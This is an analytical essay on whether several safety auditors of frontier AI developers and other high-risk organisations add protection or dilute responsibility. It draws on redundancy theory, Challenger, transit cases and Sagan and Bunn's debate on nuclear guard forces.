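# Redundancy and overlap in safety audits: when several auditors help and when they dilute responsibility

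## What an audit regime is, and how two of them can relate

In a safety audit, people who did not do a piece of work check whether it meets a stated standard. Airlines, nuclear plants, banks and, more recently, AI developers undergo these audits, and one organisation often faces several at once. Engineers, political scientists and regulators have long disagreed about whether several audits make a dangerous technology safer than one good audit would.

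A frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable that exist, can accumulate several audits. Suppose one does business in Illinois and Europe and is one of the six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six have agreed to form an internal monitoring team and to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. From January 2028, an Illinois statute will require the company to retain an independent auditor every year, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). If the company has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, somebody must assure its board that it manages systemic risks adequately. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal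 audit function* (2025) considers internal auditors for this task.

By 2028, then, the company could have one auditor to satisfy Illinois, another to satisfy the accord, an assurance provider to satisfy the Europeans, and its own team. The number of auditors doesn't show whether they are doing four different checks or repeating the same check at roughly four times the price.

### Audits and audit regimes

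An audit is an examination by someone other than those who did the work, against stated criteria, that ends in a reported conclusion. The organisation being examined is the auditee. This definition of an audit is close to the standard international one, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* gives as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. Auditors are independent in this sense if they are not responsible for the work they examine, regardless of who pays them. A company's internal audit team therefore counts, provided that its members do not build or run what they examine.

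Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work by third parties with deep and secure access to a developer's non-public information, arguing that outsiders rightly distrust companies that assess themselves. They divide the work into verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true (such as how much computing power went into training a model), and evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. The wider definition is better for comparing several checkers because it includes internal auditors, whose value is also disputed.

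Testing, inspection and regulation are related to auditing but differ from it. Testing measures how a thing behaves under chosen conditions, as when engineers try to coax a model into writing a computer virus. An auditor may use the results but must still judge them against a criterion. Inspection compares one item with its specification at one moment, whereas an audit usually also examines the procedures that produced the item. Regulation sets rules and enforces them, a power that the role of auditor does not itself carry. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation and to a company's own safety work, and add that it requires a meaningful set of standards.

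An audit regime is the set of rules that settle who audits, what they examine, what access they get, to whom they report and what follows from a bad finding. The Illinois statute addresses each of these. An independent and suitably experienced third party, with access to all necessary materials, examines whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The developer sends a redacted report to two state offices, and violations of the statute carry civil penalties. The White House accord specifies much less. It does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, though she runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it also creates no new regulatory requirements, and the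 auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

Such differences determine how much a clean report is worth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They regard the lowest level as the peak of current practice in AI and the top two as not yet feasible. Two audits of the same company can therefore have the same name and subject even though one auditor would detect a lie that the other would repeat in its report.

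### Four relations between audits

Two auditors duplicate each other when they use the same method on the same evidence to answer the same question. Duplication guards against bad execution of the method, but not against flaws in the method itself. For example, two firms might each give the same model the same published list of five hundred dangerous chemistry questions and count the refusals. If one firm miscounts, or skews its figures to please the client, the other firm's count will probably expose it. But if the list omits a whole family of poisons, both firms will pass a model that explains how to make them.

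A second audit can do more if it addresses the same question with a different method. To test whether a model could be stolen, one auditor might read the access rules and interview the staff who apply them, while another hires hackers to attempt the theft. The interviews may reveal an administrator who shares passwords, and the attack may reveal a forgotten server that appears in no document. This is called diverse redundancy, and it works because problems that are hard for one auditor to find may be easy for the other. Using auditors with different training, evidence or funders can have the same effect.

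Auditors who ask different questions divide the labour. For example, one might examine whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, while another examines whether thieves could copy the model. However good their work, neither backs the other up, so if the first auditor misses a flaw in the biological safeguards, the second will not catch it. Division of labour can also leave a risk that no audit covers. In this example, neither auditor examines what the model might do when the company's own staff use it before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, and they accept specialised audits on the condition that all the audits together cover the company's digital systems, hardware and governance.

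A single audit can also leave a gap if legislators define its scope too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

Finally, one auditor can supervise another by examining its work. A supervisor might pull twenty files from an audit firm's records and check whether the evidence in each supports the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The non-profit would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Supervision helps uncover the auditee's faults only indirectly. The supervisor may come across one in a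 file, or the auditors may work more carefully because they expect to be checked.

Real audits often mix these relations, and the written rules may not determine the mixture. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, the internal team checks that the company's controls operate as intended, and the external auditor assesses whether those controls are working, which is nearly the same question. The accord allows the external auditor to duplicate the internal team's checks by rerunning them, to add diverse redundancy by attacking the controls from outside, or to supervise the team by reading its files and judging whether it did its job. The Illinois auditor has a different task, since the statute concerns compliance with what NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the companies' "own standards", but that auditor must also assess internal controls in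 detail. Whether the company in the opening example has four checks or one therefore depends on what its auditors do.

### Overlap and redundancy

Two audit regimes overlap when they cover the same matter, even if nobody has arranged for either to catch what the other misses. Redundancy exists when a second check can catch a failure that the first has missed. A lawyer can establish overlap by reading the two sets of rules, but establishing redundancy requires knowing how each check works and how it fails.

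Everyday speech blurs the distinction, because "redundant" commonly means superfluous. Engineers use the word for spare capacity that keeps a system going. Martin Landau, a political scientist, applied the engineers' sense to government in his 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The essay opens with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau observed that a commercial airliner is a very redundant system and credited its reliability to its redundancy. The redundancy in this example lies within a single machine and involves no overlap between agencies' remits. A single audit regime can also contain redundancy, for instance by requiring two teams to reach their conclusions separately.

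Conversely, two regimes can overlap without being redundant. Suppose two regulators are both responsible for the cybersecurity of AI models, and both accept the same test report from the developer. Their remits are identical, but both miss any error in the report.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has catalogued cases of this kind for years. In GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), agencies overlap when they have similar goals, engage in similar activities or target similar beneficiaries, and they duplicate each other when they do the same things or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries. Its examples include eight federal agencies that all oversaw some part of consumer product safety in 2014. The guide states that these labels do not indicate whether the outcome is good or bad, tells analysts to look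 for positive as well as negative effects, and allows that several agencies may be appropriate where a task is large or complex. Still, GAO was looking for savings, and it treated overlap as a possible early sign of duplication. An engineer who found eight separate safeguards on an aircraft might instead presume that they were useful, but under either presumption someone still has to examine what the second check would catch.

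### Misses and false alarms

An audit's miss rate is the probability that it fails to report a fault that is there, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it reports a fault that is not there.

Suppose a company has 1,000 safety controls, 50 of which are faulty. An auditor reports 40 of the faulty controls and misses 10, a miss rate of 20 per cent. The auditor also reports 19 of the 950 sound controls as faulty, a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. Neither rate means much without the other, because an auditor who reported every control as faulty would miss nothing and still be useless. A low false alarm rate also does not mean that most alarms are true. If only 5 of the 1,000 controls were faulty, the same auditor would on average find 4 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, so roughly five reports in six would be wrong.

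If the company in the original case adds a second auditor with the same two rates, that auditor may find all ten of the overlooked faults or none of them. The miss rate alone does not determine which. The second auditor will also raise false alarms. The company can avoid investigating most of these by acting only on faults that both auditors report, but it will then leave more real faults unrepaired.

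Nobody can calculate an audit's miss rate from its report alone, because the report omits the faults the auditor overlooked. Estimating that rate requires planting faults beforehand, waiting for accidents or auditing again. A second audit therefore helps measure the first one's miss rate, even when it finds no new faults.

### Three views and the points on which they part

Advocates of using several auditors say that each one catches some of what the others miss. Landau argued that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

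Critics reply that adding another checker can weaken the whole system, because extra checkers share blind spots, rely on one another, make it unclear who is responsible for a failure and use up scarce experts. Scott Sagan similarly argued that more guards may make nuclear sites less secure, and the design specialist Don Norman endorsed and extended his argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

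Advocates of a shared audit want many bodies to rely on one thorough examination instead of each doing its own. Brundage and colleagues expect that with shared, independent assessments, businesses and government agencies would not have to evaluate frontier AI systems themselves, which many lack the expertise to do.

One can hold parts of more than one view. Brundage and colleagues also value outside auditors for their fresh perspective, which supports having at least one check beyond the company's own. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan himself acknowledged, and not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The dispute about auditors is similar and comes down to four points.

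One question is whether auditors fail independently. If the ten faults in the example are hard for everybody to see, a second auditor will overlook them too. A single cause, such as a misleading document that the company gave to both auditors, can also make both fail together. Advocates of several auditors need such common-cause failures to be rare, or at least avoidable through diversity among the auditors.

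The views also differ on whether checkers work less when they know others are checking too, which is called social shirking. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, observed that earlier work on redundant agencies took the agencies' actions as given, and built a game-theoretic model in which agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. If effort can vary, a miss rate measured while an auditor works alone may not hold when the same auditor works in a group.

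Responsibility for a failure is diluted when several bodies could have acted but none was clearly required to, and each can blame the others. Political scientists have argued over a version of this problem since the early 1940s. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* recounts how Herman Finer argued then, against Carl Friedrich, that ministerial responsibility in a democracy rests on clear lines of command and control.

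Brundage and colleagues expect audits to cost more at higher levels of assurance, and to cost something no matter how much of the work is automated. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps across the market. Audits also take experts' time, which affects safety because an expert who spends a month on the fourth review of one control can't spend that month on the first review of another.

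## The case for several auditors: one catches what another misses

The mathematics behind the argument for several auditors comes from early computing, when engineers had to build machines out of parts that often failed. The mathematician von Neumann gave the classic statement in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a course of lectures published in 1956. Political scientists and lawyers later applied the idea to government agencies.

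### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Von Neumann imagined a network of simple switches, each with a small, fixed probability of giving the wrong output. In a long chain of switches, the errors accumulate until the final output is as likely to be wrong as right. He proposed building three copies of the network, feeding them the same data and accepting the answer that at least two give.

Suppose each of the three copies errs with probability η, independently of the others. The vote then goes wrong only if two or three copies are wrong at once, which happens with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each copy errs once in a hundred runs, the vote errs about three times in ten thousand. Without independence, von Neumann's bound is the sum of the three error rates, or three in a hundred, which is about a hundred times higher.

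The part that counts the votes can fail too, and no machine of this design is more reliable than its last part. If the counting part errs 8 per cent of the time, repeated voting settles at an error rate of about 10 per cent. If it errs at least one time in six, the error rate approaches 50 per cent with repeated voting, however reliable the copies were initially.

To get below that floor, von Neumann replaced every wire with a large bundle of wires and read a bundle as "yes" only when at least 93 per cent of its wires carried the signal. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. If its parts failed once in 200 operations, the builder would have to copy everything about 14,000 times, which he called impractical for the technology of the day. He also noted that a quarter more copies would make the machine some 1,600 times more reliable,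 and such steep gains make redundancy very attractive in theory.

### The product rule

A fault goes undetected only if every auditor misses it. One auditor who finds a cracked valve is enough, because they can point to it. This is an advantage over von Neumann's machines, which needed a majority because nobody can tell from the answers alone which of three disagreeing computers is right.

Take 100 faults and three auditors who each miss 20 per cent. The first overlooks 20 faults. If the second auditor's misses are independent of the first's, the second overlooks a fifth of those 20, which leaves 4. The third overlooks a fifth of those 4, which leaves 0.8 on average. The joint miss rate is the product of the separate ones:

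0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

A company that wanted the same result from a single auditor would need one who misses only one fault in 125. By the same rule, even seven poor auditors who each miss half of all faults would together miss only about 0.8 per cent. The case for several auditors is therefore strongest where nobody yet knows how to make a single audit very good. Frontier AI seems to be such a field, since Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

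The number of new faults found falls quickly with each added auditor. Of the 100 faults, the first auditor finds 80, the second adds 16 and the third adds about 3. A third auditor may well be worth the trouble when any one of those three faults could destroy an aircraft, but may not be when the auditors are checking expense claims.

### The price in false alarms

Suppose now that each auditor also has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and that any one of them can stop a launch. A safe launch goes ahead only if all three clear it, which happens with probability 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. The three auditors therefore stop about 14 per cent of safe launches, whereas a single auditor would stop 5 per cent.

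The company could give the same three auditors a different rule. If misses and false alarms are both independent, the results are as follows.

| Who must object to stop a launch | Unsafe launches that go ahead | Safe launches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single auditor, working alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three auditors | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

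Majority voting does better than a single auditor in both columns, but it lets through thirteen times as many unsafe launches as a rule under which any one auditor can block a launch. If all three auditors must object to block a launch, they let through more than twice as many unsafe launches as one auditor would. The effect of adding auditors therefore depends heavily on how many objections it takes to block a launch.

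The choice between the single veto and the majority depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a company plans 1,000 launches, 10 of them unsafe. Under majority voting, the auditors stop about 7 safe launches and let about 1 unsafe one through. Under the single veto, they stop about 141 safe launches and let almost no unsafe ones through. The veto prevents roughly one more unsafe launch but stops 134 more safe ones, so it is the better rule if an unsafe launch does at least 140 times as much harm as a needless stop. A launch that could kill its crew easily meets that test, but a routine software update probably doesn't.

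A company can reduce this trade-off by letting one objection trigger a closer review instead of a cancellation. False alarms then take up only a few days' work. But the reviewer, who can dismiss an alarm, now has the same role as von Neumann's last part. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses one true alarm in five, the overall miss rate rises from 0.8 per cent to about 21 per cent, slightly worse than with one auditor whose decision was final.

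### Approvals in series and in parallel

The same trade-off appears in how organisations arrange their approvals. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's work on redundancy to both kinds of error, using NASA before and after the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as the case.

In a serial structure, every office must approve a proposal, while in a parallel structure, approval from any one office is enough. An extra office in series makes the agency less likely to launch an unsafe shuttle but more likely to ground a safe one. An extra office in parallel has the opposite effect. Auditors with a veto fit both terms, which can be confusing. They detect faults in parallel, because one detection is enough, but they approve launches in series, because a launch needs approval from all of them.

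The safer arrangement depends on how much harm a delay does. Heimann later compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, and looked especially at new treatments for AIDS. Politicians told agencies such as the FDA not to hold back important advances and to prevent major accidents. Delaying a shuttle launch by a week mostly costs money, but patients may die if a drug that would have saved them is delayed by a year, so a long chain of vetoes is harder to defend for drug approval.

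A serial check also has to be independent. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) draws on the report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, to describe a check that one man controlled. After a booster problem on a shuttle flight in April 1985, a launch constraint applied to later missions. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, both imposed such constraints and regularly waived them, and he issued six waivers in a row before Challenger's last flight. The constraint formally added a check to each of those launches, but it would have added protection only if a second office had been able to refuse the waiver.

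### Landau's argument and Bendor's test

Landau claims that an organisation with the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors. His reason, in the passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, is that every plan is an experiment, because managers usually do not know beforehand that it will work. An experiment without a control cannot show which course of action is best, so he argues that an agency should follow several competing strategies at the same time and keep them separate. If managers commit to a single strategy to save money, he warns, "the economy will be false and the control a ritual".

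Comparing two auditors' lists can help estimate how many faults both have missed. In the earlier example of a company with 50 faulty controls, the auditor finds 40 but cannot tell how many remain. Suppose a second auditor, working separately, also finds 40, and 32 of these are on the first auditor's list. The second auditor has found 32 of the first auditor's 40 faults, or 80 per cent. If the second auditor finds 80 per cent of all faults, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 48 faults, so about 2 are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate again requires the auditors to be independent, because two auditors who find the same easy faults will have very similar lists and will wrongly conclude that little remains to be found.

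Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, restated the case as an attack on efficiency. They argued that an organisation that has stripped out every spare person and machine becomes "error-intolerant", because one failed part can bring down the whole. Their examples include Chrysler, which stopped keeping stocks of parts. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. They also blamed the loss of Challenger on NASA's turn towards efficiency.

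These examples illustrate the argument but don't test it, because they include no lean organisations that ran smoothly. Landau and Chisholm's remedy is more careful than their rhetoric, however. They would first have independent experts search a design for failures that could destroy the whole programme, then add backups at those points, as Boeing did when it put three inertial navigation systems in the 747. They also accept that, beyond some point, more reliability isn't worth the money.

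Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, tested Landau's argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), using public transport in three American cities. His earlier monograph on the same cases, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, gives the findings. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rail district served overlapping routes. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while the rail district had mechanical trouble and labour disputes of its own. Because the two organisations were almost completely independent, a failure at one did not impair the other, and the combined system was more reliable than either alone.

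In Washington, D.C., one agency ran both buses and trains, and Bendor expected it to do worse. It was more reliable than he had predicted, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative technical design, so a single organisation can evidently be reliable without redundancy. But its top managers seem to have seen finishing the railway as their real mission, and they neglected the ageing buses for several years. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

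The Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 was a later, larger test of redundancy in the Bay Area. It put the Bay Bridge out of use, so drivers turned to other bridges and many commuters took the train through an underwater tube beside the bridge. According to Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake*, the tube had "huge and underused capacity". Before the earthquake, an efficiency expert would presumably have counted that capacity as waste.

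Three cities are too few to establish a general rule, and transport makes redundancy look more useful than it would be in auditing. Passengers know when their train has not come and can walk to the bus stop, but a company whose auditor has missed a fault sees only a clean report. The second auditor therefore cannot be kept in reserve and has to do the work every time, even when the first missed nothing.

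### Insurance and rivalry

An overseer can fail as an institution as well as in a single examination. The industry may capture it, so that it serves the companies it should be checking. Its staff may be incompetent, or a legislature may cut its budget. A second overseer can still catch problems when the first fails in any of these ways.

Suppose an auditor has a 10 per cent chance of being captured. It reports nothing if captured and misses 20 per cent of faults if honest, so its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 per cent. If two such auditors are captured independently, together they miss 0.28², or about 8 per cent of faults. If one company pays both, and always captures both or neither, they miss about 14 per cent. Separate funders would cut the miss rate by about two fifths without making either auditor more skilful.

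By this reasoning, the outside auditors in Illinois and under the White House accord protect poorly against capture, because the developer hires both. They may still protect against a report being suppressed, since the Illinois auditor reports to state offices and the accord's auditor reports to a committee of the developer's board.

Ting found support for the insurance argument in his model of a political principal, such as a legislature, that decides how many agencies should handle a task. Redundancy can help the principal when the agencies' policy preferences differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency has preferences close to the principal's. A legislature that already has one auditor it can trust has less reason to pay for another, at least as protection against bias.

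Rival bodies also produce information. Bendor's third case was Minneapolis–St. Paul, where two regional agencies proposed competing transit designs. *Redundancy in Public Transit* reports that their quarrel drew public attention to the basic choices and gave the state legislature time to study them. No participant had initially envisaged the system that emerged. The dispute also became too personal, and Bendor thought rules of due process would help. Two audit firms with opposite findings could help regulators in the same way, provided they have to publish their evidence and answer each other's objections.

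Lawyers have made a similar case for overlapping government programmes, which Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, describes as a "qualified defense". Airliners that can fly on one engine carry two or more, and Congress might similarly use both food stamps and a tax credit for low earners to relieve poverty, in case either fails. Doran doubts that Congress usually reasons this way. He traces redundancy to congressional committees with overlapping responsibilities, each of which benefits from having its own programmes. The United States had 82 federal programmes to ensure teacher quality, but that doesn't show that anyone had calculated a need for so many.

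Doran nonetheless sees a benefit in the committee system, because it encourages legislators to specialise and so improves what Congress knows. He weighs this against the favours that redundant programmes let legislators hand to constituents and interest groups. He would prefer to encourage redundancy while Congress is designing programmes and discourage it once agencies are running them. The Minneapolis case fits that advice well, since the rivalry there concerned plans. Safety audits fit it less well, because rival auditors can compete to design better tests, but the product rule works only if more than one of them then carries out an audit.

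### When redundancy is the best use of a budget

Military planners face the question in a harder form, because a second missile programme may cost billions. In *Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore (2012) ask when redundant forces are the best use of a fixed budget. They first distinguish four arrangements that are all called redundancy. In "true redundancy", identical units do the same task and the leadership needs only the best result, as when a message is sent along several parallel channels and has to arrive by only one. In "mission overlap", the units differ but one success is still enough. Their example is the American nuclear arsenal, which is divided among bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. If the leadership uses the output of every unit, the arrangement is expanded capacity when the units are identical and portfolio diversification when they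 differ.

Auditors can fall into several of these classes at once. Two auditors with different methods have mission overlap on any one fault, since only one of them needs to detect it. Across a whole company, they will find different faults and the board will want both lists, so they also form a diversified portfolio. This is another reason to use different methods, because a second auditor who adds nothing on one fault may still catch another that the first auditor missed.

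Blanken and Lepore list several conditions that can make redundancy optimal, including a real probability that units fail, difficulty in measuring performance, and doubts about political reliability. Safety auditing plausibly meets all three. Auditors miss faults, a clean report does not show how many they missed, and an auditor may have reasons to please someone other than the public. Blanken and Lepore also list efficiency of scale, but this justifies having many units only when the leadership can use everything they produce, so it does not support adding a second auditor who merely repeats the first one's work.

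They also attribute wasteful redundancy to agencies that want bigger budgets, contractors that want profits and politicians who want jobs for their districts. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, and one general remarked that the two were "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Audit firms have a similar interest in rules that require more audits, so an industry's support for a second audit is weak evidence that anybody needs it.

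### What the case assumes

The product rule holds only if auditors' misses are independent. Von Neumann saw that when a signal in his machines loops back to the part it came from, errors can become correlated, and the machine may store and repeat its mistakes. He shuffled the wires in each bundle so that errors from one source would not travel on together. An auditor who starts from last year's report can likewise repeat its mistakes, and rotating auditors is roughly equivalent to shuffling the wires.

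The rule also assumes that each auditor's miss rate stays the same no matter how many others there are. Von Neumann assumed a constant error rate for every part, regardless of its history or surroundings, and admitted that this was unrealistic even for electrical components. Social shirking would break the assumption among auditors, because each would miss more when others were also checking.

Finally, somebody has to act when only one auditor objects. The 0.8 per cent figure counts a fault as caught once one auditor reports it, even if two others have signed a clean report and a launch date is near. The night before Challenger flew, engineers warned that cold weather could freeze the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints and cause a disaster. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected the calls to delay.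 The Rogers Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to tell the senior officials in charge of the shuttle programme.

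## The case against: more overseers can mean less oversight

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites, and emergency deployments began at once. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could make the sites less secure. He accepted that leaders have understandable reasons to act after a disaster, if only to show that somebody is doing something, and adding guards is the simplest and most tempting response.

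Sagan argued that guards affect one another, unlike the machine parts in the product rule, and that the number of guards also affects how the people they protect behave. Bunn observed that the same problem arises wherever someone must decide how many people to give a safety-critical task, so it applies to auditing too.

### Three ways for an extra guard to backfire

Sagan's first mechanism is common-mode error, in which an added component creates a new way for the whole system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of jet engines. An aircraft with two engines can survive the loss of one. Having four engines instead adds two more that could catch fire, and a bad enough fire brings down the aircraft even if the other engines are running well.

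Suppose, using invented numbers, that each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fatal fire, and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With one engine, about 1,010 flights in a million end in a crash. With two, about 21 do, because both engines almost never stop on the same flight. With three engines the number rises to 30, and with four to 40. The second engine removes nearly all the danger from stoppages, so each further engine mainly adds to the risk of fire.

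For guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who works for the attackers. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel at Stanford, Sagan gave the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. Amid death threats in 1984, her security chiefs added guards, one of whom was a cousin of Beant Singh, her favourite guard. The two men arranged to be on duty together and shot her when they were alone with her. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Sagan and Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities.

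A backup can create a new danger even if everyone is loyal. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) recounts a case from Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. The US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only the communications had failed. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the United States might have responded to a nuclear attack that had not happened.

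Social shirking, Sagan's second mechanism, is related to the bystander effect. People tend to leave a problem to others who are present, and may also take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Sagan later gave an example in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar. In August 2007, an American air crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the warheads were conventional. Nobody had double-checked the missiles, because everyone assumed somebody else would. The plane stood on runways at the two bases for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

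In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspected that having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody caught the error. He may be right, but the crash doesn't show that fewer reviewers would have done better. The errors that large review teams catch are also hard to count, since they seldom make the news.

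The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Managers who believe a site is secure may run it harder or build more sites like it, until the extra danger cancels out the extra protection. Norman compares them to drivers who go faster once they have seat belts, and to operators who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a second limit detector to catch any problem.

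Such operators may get little warning that they have gone too far. According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, when a backup barrier prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the first barrier failed. The barriers then decay until they all fail and an accident happens, and the usual response is to add another barrier.

Norman added the "dedicated worker" problem to Sagan's three reasons. If a safety rule gets in the way of the job, the most committed staff will find a way around it. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember, because the deadline is certain and an accident seems unlikely. Norman doubted that training would solve this, because the best-motivated people work around the rules, including security professionals.

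### How much shirking is too much

Bunn describes the arithmetic of Sagan's shirking model. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone. Two guards are therefore 60 per cent effective each, and three are 45 per cent effective each. If e is each guard's effectiveness and n is the number of guards, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

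1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Two guards together are 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, effective. Adding a third lowers this to 83 per cent, and adding a sixth lowers it to zero, because by then none of the guards is doing any work.

Bunn replied in the same issue of the journal that this collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each new guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the loss starts at about 11 points and shrinks with each addition. The table compares these two assumptions with a milder multiplier of 0.95 and with no shirking.

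| Guards | No shirking | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With a multiplier of 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks near 92 per cent at five guards and declines slowly to about 85 per cent at ten. With 0.95, it approaches 100 per cent and stays there for any force of realistic size. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that people with experience do not believe effectiveness vanishes at six guards. This is weak evidence, since Sagan argues that managers misjudge the value of extra guards. But a model in which six guards are worth less than one also needs evidence, and Sagan's figures were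 only assumptions.

The second guard helps in every version. In general, two checkers catch more than one as long as each one's miss rate stays below the square root of what it would be alone. If an auditor working alone misses 20 per cent of faults, each of two auditors could miss almost 45 per cent before the pair did no better than one. Shirking is therefore a much stronger reason not to add a fifth auditor than not to add a second.

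Bunn also listed effects that Sagan had left out, some of which support Sagan's argument. A site that adds guards in a hurry may make its existing guards work longer hours, relax background checks, shorten training, or hold down pay to limit the cost. Interviews and other sources gave some evidence that all of this was happening at American nuclear power plants after regulators ordered tighter security.

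Adding guards can also improve security. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might make each of them more willing to fight. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. It can also better withstand a traitor, since one among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty probably would not be.

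To show how much these effects could matter, Bunn drew a curve for a site where a single guard is 10 per cent effective and each added guard, up to the tenth, makes every guard 20 per cent more effective than before. Five guards are then about 69 per cent effective together, and nine are about 99 per cent effective. The Gandhi case, however, shows that the two-person rule protects nobody if the two people can choose each other.

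No public data show which curve is right, and Bunn thought the answer probably differs between sites and countries. He also doubted that a single percentage could describe a guard force, because twenty guards may be no better than ten against three attackers but much better against fifteen. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with weapons like those in laser tag, and he proposed using these exercises to measure how performance changes with the size of the force. Independent teams would have to design them, because guard forces are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. Even then, guards who know they are being tested will probably shirk less than usual.

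Sagan recalled in 2017 that the exchange made him and Bunn realise they lacked good empirical work on insider threats, so they collected case studies. These can show how an insider gets past the guards, but they can't establish the shape of Bunn's curve.

### What the formal models add

Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. A country starts with eight guards but needs ten. Its managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire until they think they have closed it. If adding guards has no side effects, security returns to the desired level. If attackers can infiltrate the force, security rises and then falls, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards, which makes it worse.

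In the simulation, shirking alone wastes guards but does not make security fall in the long run. It does make infiltration worse, because managers have to hire more people to get the same protection. Overcompensation alone does not make security fall either, but it keeps the number of dangerous facilities so close to what the guards can protect that a few infiltrators can make it fall. The journal version, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), therefore counts two of Sagan's three hypotheses as supported, common-mode error and shirking.

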